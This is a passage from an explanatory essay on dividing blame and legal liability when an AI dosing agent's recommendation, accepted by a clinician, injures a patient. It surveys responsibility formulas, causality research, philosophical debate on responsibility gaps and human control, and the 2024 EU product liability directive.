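| Max-efficient rationality | 1 in total, any split | 0 each | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | No | No | No | No |
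| Average participation | 1/2 each | 4/21 each | Yes | Weaker form | No | Weaker form |

### More blame for better results

The Shapley value violates performance monotonicity, which matters for anyone who supervises an agent. Suppose a clinician can work out her own doses or follow the agent's. Her own doses save 80 of every 100 patients, whatever the agent proposes. Following the agent saves 79 with its current, faulty policy, but would save 84 with the best policy it could have had.

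The reviewer should use her own doses, since one more patient survives than if she follows the agent. Marginal contribution gives her a blame score of 1 for following the agent and 0 for ignoring it. The Shapley value gives her 0.5 for following it and 2 for ignoring it. Half of her Shapley score depends on what would happen if the agent corrected its policy first. The hospital doesn't have this better agent, but if it did, four more patients would die if she ignored it. The Shapley value therefore gives her four times as much blame for ignoring the current agent, even though doing so saves more patients.

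Triantafyllou and his co-authors proved that no method of dividing blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. A small change to the example shows why. Suppose her own doses also save 79 patients. If she follows the agent, only the agent's policy needs to change, so invariance gives her zero blame. If she uses her own doses, neither party can improve the result alone, but together they could save five more patients. Symmetry and efficiency then require them to split the blame for those five equally, at 2.5 each. Her blame rises from 0 to 2.5 even though 79 patients are saved either way, which violates performance monotonicity.

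Average participation is a compromise. It takes the improvement each possible group could have achieved, divides it equally among the group's members who can make a difference in at least one group, and averages the resulting shares over all groups. In the original example, the clinician's score falls from about 1.17 to 0.67 when she switches to her own doses, as it should. This fall is no longer guaranteed if her switch also changes which parties can make a difference, as it does in the modified example.

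The price is that some of the loss goes unassigned. In the three-party example, the scores add up to only 4/7 of it.

### Testing the formulas

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the methods in two simulated environments. In one, a program steered an actor across a grid with dangerous squares, and an overseer could replace its moves for a small penalty. The overseer used a model of the steering program to learn when to intervene. Some versions of the model overestimated how often the program moved well, and others underestimated it. An overseer with a correct model performs best, so it should get the least blame. It did under marginal contribution and average participation, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, an overseer could get less blame if its model was wrong.

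In the other environment, four programs earned a reward only if enough of them chose a particular action, and none of them chose it. Marginal contribution assigned more total blame than the loss when one program would have been enough, and no blame when at least two were needed. The Shapley value always divided the whole loss among the programs. Average participation assigned less blame as the number of programs needed rose, down to a fifteenth of the loss when all four were needed.

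The researchers then introduced errors into what the investigator knew about the parties' policies. Putting a best estimate of the policies into the Shapley formula typically gave some party too much blame, and the excess grew with the error. A Blackstone-consistent version assigns each party the lowest blame it could have under any plausible combination of policies. This version never overblamed anyone, but it assigned less blame in total as the uncertainty grew. The Blackstone-consistent versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the errors were small. The drawback of this leniency is that parties who expect no penalty have less reason to improve.

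### Which action caused this injury?

The family can't learn from a policy score why the patient lost two fingers, because the score averages over all the patients the unit might treat. An agent that overdoses people with poor circulation therefore gets blame even in a month when the unit admits no such patients. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) instead ask which actions were "actual causes" of one outcome.

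The usual legal test for causation is whether the outcome would have happened but for the action. If several actions had to be different, the cause is the smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. The test gives odd results when a party reacts to earlier events. Suppose the agent proposes an overdose at nine o'clock and the clinician gives it. At ten, the agent detects that the drug is flowing and proposes no change. If it had proposed a safe dose at nine, it would have proposed the overdose at ten. Changing only the nine o'clock proposal therefore doesn't save the patient, so the but-for cause also includes the harmless ten o'clock proposal to change nothing.

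A definition of cause by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handles this case by letting the investigator hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. With the ten o'clock proposal fixed at "no change", the overdose at nine is a cause by itself. But the definition can also count a helpless person's action as a cause. In an example from the 2022 paper, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. But when the poisoned wine is held fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death.

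Triantafyllou and colleagues start from the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set is a cause only if whoever took it would have had the same information in the altered history. Otherwise it is a contingency, a circumstance that has to be different but isn't a cause. The overdose at nine is a cause because the agent's information is the same in both histories, while the proposal at ten is a contingency because that information would be different. The bodyguard's action is not in the set, because changing the assassin's action alone would save the victim.

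An older measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern calculates a party's degree of responsibility by dividing the number of its actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. The agent's responsibility for the overdose is then 1/2 because it was disposed to repeat the mistake, but it would have been 1 if the agent had been disposed to try only once. The 2022 paper removes this difference by leaving a party's own contingencies out of the count, which gives 1 in both cases. It then takes a weighted average over all the causes.

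The choice of weights can determine which agent gets more of the blame. The researchers analysed 250 games of a team version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, that two programs had failed to win. In one drawn game with five cards per player, they found 19 combinations of cause and circumstances. Most of the responsibility shifted from one player to the other as the weights accounted for more detail. In half of the games with six cards per player, the Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified at least two of the twelve actions as causes. Correcting such errors changed the players' responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the measure.

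### Effects that run through the clinician

A different recommendation might have saved a patient either because the treatment was better or because the clinician would have responded differently. Suppose the agent recommended a moderately high dose, the clinician accepted it, and the patient died. Recommending an absurdly high dose might have saved the patient by prompting the clinician to override it, but that wouldn't make it a better recommendation.

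*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect that an agent's recommendation has through the clinician's actions from its other effects by comparing three histories. The first is what actually happened. In the second, the agent makes a different recommendation. In the third, the agent acts as it originally did, but the clinician acts as she would have in the second. If the patient does better in the third history than in the first, the improvement came from the change in the clinician's actions.

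The researchers applied this to a sepsis simulator in which an AI proposed one of eight treatments and a simulated clinician could override it. From failed treatments, they picked out the AI recommendations that, if different, would have given the patient at least an 80% chance of success. Even when the clinician trusted the AI a good deal, nearly 40% of these recommendations had most of their effect through her response. When she trusted it completely, the effect through her response fell to zero. An investigator who looked only at the total effect would often blame the AI's treatment for a failure that depended on how the clinician reacted to it.

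The method also works for a clinician's action. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated patient whose treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Giving a vasopressor instead would have had an 82% chance of success. Of the effect of this change in treatment, 54.4% came through changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the clinician and the AI would have done next.

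The researchers suggest that the clinician could be expected to predict how a drug affects a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond. On that view, she would bear 73.5% of the blame for her action. This refinement is useful to a hospital that retrains its agent every month, because its clinicians are always working with an unfamiliar version. But the percentage comes from one simulated case, and the calculation doesn't determine who should answer for the remaining 26.5%.

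### Finding the failed step in a log

Developers face a similar problem when several language-model agents work on one task and the result is wrong. In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* proposed using another language model to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log.

The answer depends on what "decisive" means. The researchers who labelled the failures for that work chose the earliest mistake that led to the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. In the two-party dosing example, the decisive step is the agent's proposal under the first definition and the clinician's acceptance under the second, because she could still have stopped the dose until then. The Shapley value divides the blame equally. A hospital that used the inevitability rule would nearly always blame the last person to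 check, however many faults came before.

Even with an agreed definition, the models often blame the wrong agent or step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 67% of short logs (nine steps on average) and the right step in 51%. In longer logs (29 steps on average), it identified the right agent in 82% and the right step in 36%. This accuracy may be enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but not to settle who was at fault.

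Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of smaller models. For one model, a classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, compared with at most 14% when they asked the model directly. They conclude that models contain more information about failures than their answers show. But the classifiers had an advantage, because they were trained on labelled failures and the models were not.

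### What the formulas take for granted

All the formulas for dividing blame need a model of the environment, because they depend on what would have happened under policies that nobody followed. A hospital with detailed logs can estimate some of these outcomes, but it still has to infer the clinician's policy from her past decisions.

Questions about one patient are harder still. Suppose half of all patients survive on dose A and half on dose B, and a patient on dose A has died. Perhaps the same patients would survive on either dose, in which case dose B wouldn't have helped. Or dose B might save exactly the patients who die on dose A, in which case it would have saved this one. Both explanations fit the data, and more records of the same kind wouldn't show which is right.

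The 2023 and 2024 papers resolve this by assuming that luck works in the same direction whatever the treatment, which in this example selects the first explanation. The 2023 researchers tested the assumption in an artificial environment where they knew the true causes, and found that getting it wrong could seriously distort the results. In the sepsis simulator, varying the assumption changed their results little, but they had no true answer to compare them with.

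The investigator also has to choose a benchmark. Even knowing the ideal dose wouldn't make it obvious what counts as the clinician's best available policy. If it is fair to assume she had five minutes at the bedside, she could have caught the error in the two-party example, and her Shapley value is one half. If she had only one minute and couldn't have caught it, her share is zero and the agent's is one. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which scores the individual actions within one episode, has a similar difficulty because the scores depend on which "default" actions replace the real ones.

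Each party's share of the blame also depends on which parties are included. If the hospital's safety committee could also have prevented the error by itself, adding it to the two-party example reduces the original parties' Shapley values from one half to one third each. A developer who expects blame therefore has an incentive to argue for including more parties.

In these calculations, a tired clinician gets the same score as a program that lets through the same errors. The hospital may have set her hours, but this affects her score only if the investigator counts the hospital as a party or lowers the benchmark for tired people.

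Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for differences in ability when dividing responsibility. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, one would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the other 60%. They would still have crashed 12% of the time, so braking would have reduced the probability of a crash by 0.88, and this is the amount of responsibility to divide. The Shapley value assigns 0.64 to the car that was better able to stop and 0.24 to the other, although neither braked.

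The same reasoning would reduce the blame on an exhausted clinician, which seems fair. It would also increase the blame on a well-trained clinician who missed the same error, so better training at a hospital would increase its clinicians' share of the blame for any errors they still missed.

### Contribution without fault

A party can contribute a great deal to an outcome without doing anything wrong. In the 2021 paper's example, two drivers collide at a junction while both are below the speed limit. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision in any other way. The other would probably have avoided it by speeding. A calculation based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the second driver, who broke no rule.

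*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a real accident in which a test based on who could have prevented the outcome points to the victim. One author's uncle was trying to obey the law when he braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind, injuring him. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time whatever its driver did, so only the uncle could have prevented the collision.

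Triantafyllou and his co-authors present their outcome-based approach as a complement to judging people by rules and duties, and Mu and Najib say that they are not formalising moral responsibility. Moral fault also depends on what a person knew and could reasonably do, and a jury that divides damages may weigh conduct that these formulas leave out. A hospital can still use the scores to find which change would have prevented the most harm. In the junction example, the change with the largest effect is to drive faster, so the result also has to be checked against the rules.

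## Whether learning agents leave a gap in moral responsibility

An investigation may show which change would have prevented an injury without showing that anyone deserves blame for it. Some philosophers argue that learning agents will cause harms for which nobody is to blame, although it seems that someone should be. They call this a responsibility gap.

### Matthias's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

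1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The people who make and use a learning agent can't adequately predict or control what it does.
3. The agent can't be morally responsible either.
4. Some harms that learning agents cause are therefore nobody's responsibility.

Matthias bases the first premise on how people treat ordinary machines. An owner can learn from the manual how a machine will behave, and so can control it. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

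The second premise rests largely on reinforcement learning. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer chose a sound learning method but couldn't have foreseen this behaviour. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve, so its maker can't remove them all in advance. According to Matthias, knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't let the manufacturer predict a particular failure.

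Matthias attributes such errors to the machine but doesn't discuss whether the machine could deserve blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, reports the usual assumption that these machines are not enough like agents in the philosophical sense to bear responsibility. That seems right for a dosing agent, which can't understand why an injury matters and is corrected, not punished, by retraining. The other two premises are more doubtful.

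### An injury after everyone took care

In one version of the dosing example, nobody was careless. The company tested its agent thoroughly and warned the hospital that retraining could change it. Before each release, the hospital ran the new version on 1,000 past cases, including many patients with poor circulation. By June, the agent had learned to recommend high doses for patients who had both poor circulation and a rare pattern of blood results. None of the test cases had this combination. The dose was within the hospital's limits, and the clinician accepted it after examining the patient's hands and finding them warm, but the patient lost two fingers.

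If Matthias is right, neither the company, the hospital nor the clinician is responsible, because none of them knew what the agent had learned. But this case differs from most of Matthias's because a clinician is present. He considers having an expert check the results of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, and rejects the idea because the program is meant for places without one, whereas the hospital has an expert at the bedside.

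Matthias also argues that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. The argument therefore applies to a recommending agent only when the user can't properly judge its recommendations. The June dose meets this condition because it depended on a pattern no clinician would have recognised.

### When deploying the agent is the fault

Königs argues that people can be to blame for harm caused by a machine whose behavior they couldn't predict. He imagines an engineer who deploys a self-driving vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to identify or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. She couldn't have known exactly what it would do, but she is to blame because she should have taken more care. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious.

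Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly describing its dangers, but treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift did. The two are hard to separate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a drunk driver who can no longer control the car. He is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, a hospital that released an untested version would be to blame for the resulting injury, even if it couldn't have predicted which patient would be injured.

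But using an unpredictable agent isn't always wrong. Suppose the agent saves ten more patients a year than the clinicians would alone, and causes one injury like the June one. The hospital is probably right to use it, even though it can expect an injury eventually. How often to retrain the agent is a separate choice. If monthly retraining saves no more patients than yearly retraining but leaves too little time for testing, the hospital may be to blame for the schedule even though it was right to use the agent.

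Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is excused when the machine is autonomous. The dosing example suggests an answer. A programmer who wrote the harmful rule into an infusion pump might well have been careless, but nobody wrote the agent's rule. This answer is not conclusive, because a careful programmer can also make an honest mistake. Königs raises a similar difficulty for the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a gap exists only if a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. That person's responsibility depends on the details one imagines.

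### Control without exact prediction

People can also control an agent without predicting each of its actions. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some cost below a limit:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ ε

Here J(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward, C(π) is the quantity being limited, and ε is the limit. The limit can apply to every step, such as a maximum dose, or to an average, such as one serious injury per 1,000 patients. With a maximum dose, the hospital knows that no future version of the agent will recommend more than that dose, however it learns. An average limit protects an individual patient less, because the agent can meet it and still injure that patient.

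Neither limit would have prevented the June injury, since the dose was within the permitted range and such injuries were rare. Limits work best against harms that somebody has thought of, so they weaken Matthias's second premise but do not refute it.

Control can also be shared. The company designed the learning method, the hospital set the retraining schedule, and the clinician could refuse the dose. If the company had shown clinicians which measurements most affected each recommendation, the clinician might have questioned the role of the blood results. The three together may therefore have had enough control to prevent the injury, although none had enough alone. Whether they should have cooperated depends on how much care it is reasonable to expect.

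### Is harm without blame a problem?

Even if nobody is to blame for the June injury, that might not matter much. One worry is that developers and hospitals will take less care if nobody can fairly blame them. Königs replies that carelessness remains blameworthy, so people still have a reason to avoid it. He adds that it may be fair to make people compensate a victim even if they don't deserve blame.

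His reply about incentives works only if people can tell who took reasonable care. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that it is still unclear how to set such a standard for AI. If reasonable care includes testing rare combinations of symptoms, the hospital was negligent in June, but if it requires only tests on past cases, the injury was bad luck.

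In 2016, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared harms caused by autonomous systems to the collapse of a well-built bridge. Society accepts that bridges sometimes fall through nobody's fault, and Simpson and Müller would accept the same of autonomous systems if engineers had made the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this could leave engineers to decide how much risk is acceptable. They note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, partly because those opinions can reflect the profession's own interests.

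Another worry is that harm without responsibility is disrespectful. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, argued that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin". Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments. He says the best way is to avoid killing civilians, which might require autonomous weapons. He extends this reasoning to civilian machines.

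This is a persuasive reason not to ban a dosing agent that saves lives. But the patient's family may want an explanation more than someone to blame, and a lower death rate doesn't give them that explanation.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is at least four problems. Their "moral accountability" includes explaining oneself to a patient or a colleague, not only to someone who can impose consequences.

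| Gap | What is missing | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | The company, hospital and clinician all took care |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to others | The clinician can't tell the family why the dose was so high |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a forum that judges them | A public hospital refers questions to the company, which keeps its method secret |
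| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers think patient safety is only the hospital's job |

The gaps have different causes, so a hospital can't close them all in the same way. A secrecy clause in a contract can create a gap in public accountability even if the software never learns. Better explanations would help the clinician answer the family, but they might not establish that anyone was to blame. If engineers find out in August why the agent recommended the June dose, that doesn't show anyone could have predicted it in June. But a hospital could be to blame for knowingly releasing a dangerously unpredictable agent even if nobody ever explained the dose.

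### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend addressing all four gaps by designing for "meaningful human control". The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people rather than computers to keep control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may do no more than press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

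A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change appropriately if those facts or reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Its answers were good, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

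A dosing agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it lowers the dose whenever a patient's record mentions a circulation specialist. This works as long as doctors refer every patient with poor circulation, but any such patient they don't refer gets the high dose. The hospital could find the fault by changing only the referral in a test record and checking whether the dose changes.

The tracking condition applies to people and software as a combined system. If clinicians reliably noticed cold fingers and reduced the dose, clinicians and agent together could meet the condition even if the agent ignored circulation. But the hospital would have to test whether clinicians do this.

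Retraining makes it harder to establish tracking, which means that a system responds to human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to do this "demonstrably and verifiably", and tests of an agent's March version can't show that its June version does so. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think some systems that reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control for this reason. A hospital that retrains its agent monthly can still test each version before release. If the agent changed its policy after every patient, the hospital would have to rely on fixed limits and automatic checks.

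The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect others. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse.

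A change in the agent's policy can produce the same situation in a hospital. The company's engineers may know retraining has made the agent less reliable for rare patients, but regard the doses as the hospital's concern. The clinician may know she will have to answer for the dose, but assume the agent still works as it did when she trained on it in March. The hospital could meet the tracing condition by appointing a doctor to compare each new version of the agent with the last, and giving that doctor enough time and training, and the power to block a release.

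Even with such a doctor, there could be injuries for which no one is to blame. She might understand the agent well, accept her responsibility and still miss a combination of symptoms that no reasonable person would have tested. She would then have to explain her decision but would not deserve blame for it. Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a commander can have such control over a weapon and deliberately use it for an unlawful attack.

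### The clinician who accepted the dose

A simpler answer to Matthias is that whoever accepts a recommendation is accountable for it. This is correct as far as the duty to explain goes. The clinician had the authority to refuse the dose, so the family can reasonably ask why she didn't. She may also have had a duty to check the system before her shift began. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible.

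Whether she deserves blame is a different question. In the careful version of the example, she examined the patient and had no reason to refuse. If she had approved the dose without examining the patient, she would deserve at least some blame. Her signature is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether she examined the patient.

Blaming whoever signed can also protect people who had more control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure largely outside their control, which protects the technology's reputation.

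One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

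Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing about the clogging for weeks.

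The case shows why the last person to act is a poor default choice for blame, though it doesn't establish how much blame the operators deserved. The clinician in the dosing example sees one number on a screen, while other people designed and retrained the agent and may have decided how long she has for each patient. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they are unable to prevent.

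### How people divide blame in experiments

Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the shared-control cars, either the person or the machine drove, while the other monitored and could override the driver.

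When the driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants mainly blamed the monitor, and blame did not reliably differ between people and machines. A clinician who replaces a good dose with a harmful one is in a similar position to the monitor.

In other stories, the driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to intervene, much as a clinician might accept a bad recommendation. Both had made a mistake, but in each of the first two experiments participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combined blame with causal responsibility.

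The difference arose because sharing control with a person reduced the blame on the machine. In the second experiment, the average ratings for the machine or its manufacturer were:

| Who controlled the car | Rating for the machine or manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 |
| Machine drove, person monitored | 59.5 |
| Person drove, machine monitored | 48.5 |

If the same is true of dosing agents, a company could reduce its share of the blame by adding a human reviewer, even if the reviewer prevented no injuries. Awad and colleagues fear that juries will underreact to faults in automated cars, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than leaving standards to the courts.

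The size of the effect is uncertain. The difference between human and machine was only 3.6, 10.7 and 2.6 points in the other three experiments, one of which involved a choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. All the cases were hypothetical and involved cars, and people may judge a doctor differently from a driver. The ratings also measure whom people blame, which is a separate question from who deserves blame.

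### Nobody responsible, or too many people to single out?

An injured patient's family may be unable to find anyone to blame, either because nobody is responsible or because many people are. Political theorists have long called the second case the problem of many hands. It arises in government departments and large companies as well as with AI, and Königs distinguishes it from responsibility gaps that a machine's autonomy creates.

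With a small change, the dosing example becomes a problem of many hands. Suppose the company knew that it had tested too few rare combinations but put off further tests until the next release. Suppose also that the hospital halved its own test set to save time, and the clinician only glanced at the patient's hands. Each lapse was minor, and perhaps none would have caused the injury without the others. But all three parties were careless, and none of them can use the agent's unpredictability as an excuse.

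Fuller records would help in this version, because investigators could use them to identify each lapse, even if they disagreed about how to divide the blame. In the version where everyone took care, better records would only confirm that nobody was at fault. Mistaking a problem of many hands for a true gap therefore lets careless people escape criticism, while the opposite mistake encourages people to look for a scapegoat.

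For agents that only recommend, the arguments mostly support the claim that many people are responsible and none is clearly more responsible than the rest. A harmful recommendation usually takes effect only if someone accepts it, and other people have chosen to deploy the agent, retrain it and release the new version. If Königs is right, there is a true gap only if all of them took reasonable care. The June injury shows that this can happen, but nobody appears to have measured how often it does. A gap is more likely when the agent relies on patterns that users can't assess, or changes faster than anyone can test it.

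Even when there is a true gap in responsibility, someone can still answer to the family. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* asks whether certain people could take responsibility for a harm caused by AI just by declaring that they do. A medical director who did so could take on duties to investigate, explain and apologise. It is harder to see how the declaration could make her blameworthy for an injury she had no reasonable way to prevent. The hospital can assign those duties before it first uses the agent, so that the family can get an explanation without first having to establish who was at fault.

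## Who pays when a recommendation causes harm

The patient who lost two fingers may need money for treatment and lost wages as well as an explanation. Under negligence law, a person or company pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries its defective product causes, however careful it was. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work.

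If the company, the hospital and the clinician all took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails. A vicarious liability claim fails too, because no employee did anything wrong. The patient could then get compensation only through product liability, and only if the agent counts as a product and its June policy counts as defective.

### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law and was written with software in mind. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and the 1985 law still governs older ones.

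Software counts as a product under the directive whether it comes on a device, through the cloud or by subscription. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on somebody else's agent. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

If a recommending agent's bad advice causes harm, its developer could argue that the agent is not a defective product, because information is not a product. The developer could cite a 2021 ruling by the EU Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

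That argument looks weak for a dosing agent. The directive's preamble mentions AI systems and refers to damage that software causes "through its execution", and the agent's software produces a proposed dose when it runs. The argument seems stronger for an assistant that answers a health question in prose, much as the columnist did. No court has tested the argument because the directive does not yet apply to any product.

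### Defects that appear after the sale

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Unpredictability is therefore a weak defence for the manufacturer, although it matters a great deal in the debate over moral responsibility.

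Courts must also consider the product's foreseeable use, which under the preamble includes use by people who lose concentration. If a developer knows that clinicians tend to accept whatever dose is on the screen, a design that is safe only when they check every dose may be defective, and a warning to check every dose would not cure the defect.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. The directive removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises someone else's changes. So if the company that built the dosing agent had agreed to monthly retraining, it probably can't avoid liability by blaming the hospital's records.

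Suppose instead that the contract forbade retraining, the company had no means of updating the agent, and the hospital retrained it anyway. The hospital may then be liable, because the directive treats as a manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Where product-safety rules don't define "substantial", the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. A retrained policy that overdoses a group of patients could meet both conditions.

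Retraining might also bring an old agent under the new law. If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, then under the preamble the modified product counts as entering service when the change happens. An agent installed in March 2026 would start under the 1985 law, but a substantial change in March 2027 could bring it under the new directive. The change would also restart the ten-year period after which claims normally lapse. Courts would probably find it hard to date such a change in an agent that shifts a little every month.

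A careful developer can also escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within its control. In June, engineers knew how to test the agent on patients with both poor circulation and a rare pattern of blood results, but they had no reason to pick that combination out of thousands. A court could decide that the defect was discoverable, and the developer would then pay for an injury that reasonable care would not have prevented. The developer could reply that no practical programme of tests would have found the defect. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

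### What the patient has to prove

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Few patients could do this without the developer's files, so the directive lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, if that is proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, but the company can't refuse disclosure just because the evidence contains them. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

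The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Under the preamble, missing logs count as a breach of such a rule if the law requires the product to keep them. A developer that saves money on record-keeping may therefore be more likely to have to pay damages.

Another presumption applies if complexity would still cause the patient excessive difficulty after disclosure. The patient then only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of complexity, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the system works.

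Suppose the patient's expert estimates a 65% chance that the high dose caused the loss of the fingers and a 35% chance that sepsis alone would have caused it. A court that normally requires a high degree of probability would reject the claim. Under the presumption, the patient could win if the court takes "likely" to mean more probable than not. The company may rebut this and every other presumption.

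The clinician's part in the injury does not reduce what the company owes the patient. If several manufacturers are liable, the patient can claim the whole sum from any of them. Formulas for dividing blame would matter only when the companies later argue about who should reimburse whom.

### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

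| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient loses two fingers | Yes, including lost income, and pain and suffering where national law allows |
| A defective video feed causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| An AI assistant destroys a user's family photographs | Yes, unless the user can restore them at no cost |
| An AI assistant destroys a company's accounts | No |
| A tenant overpays because two pricing agents learned not to undercut each other | No |
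| Screening software rejects a job applicant because of age | No |

These limits suit a dosing agent, but they exclude much of the harm that other recommenders can do. Bad advice about rent, loans or investments usually costs people money without injuring them, which lawyers call pure economic loss. People who suffer it need another basis for a claim, such as contract, competition or national negligence law.

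### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

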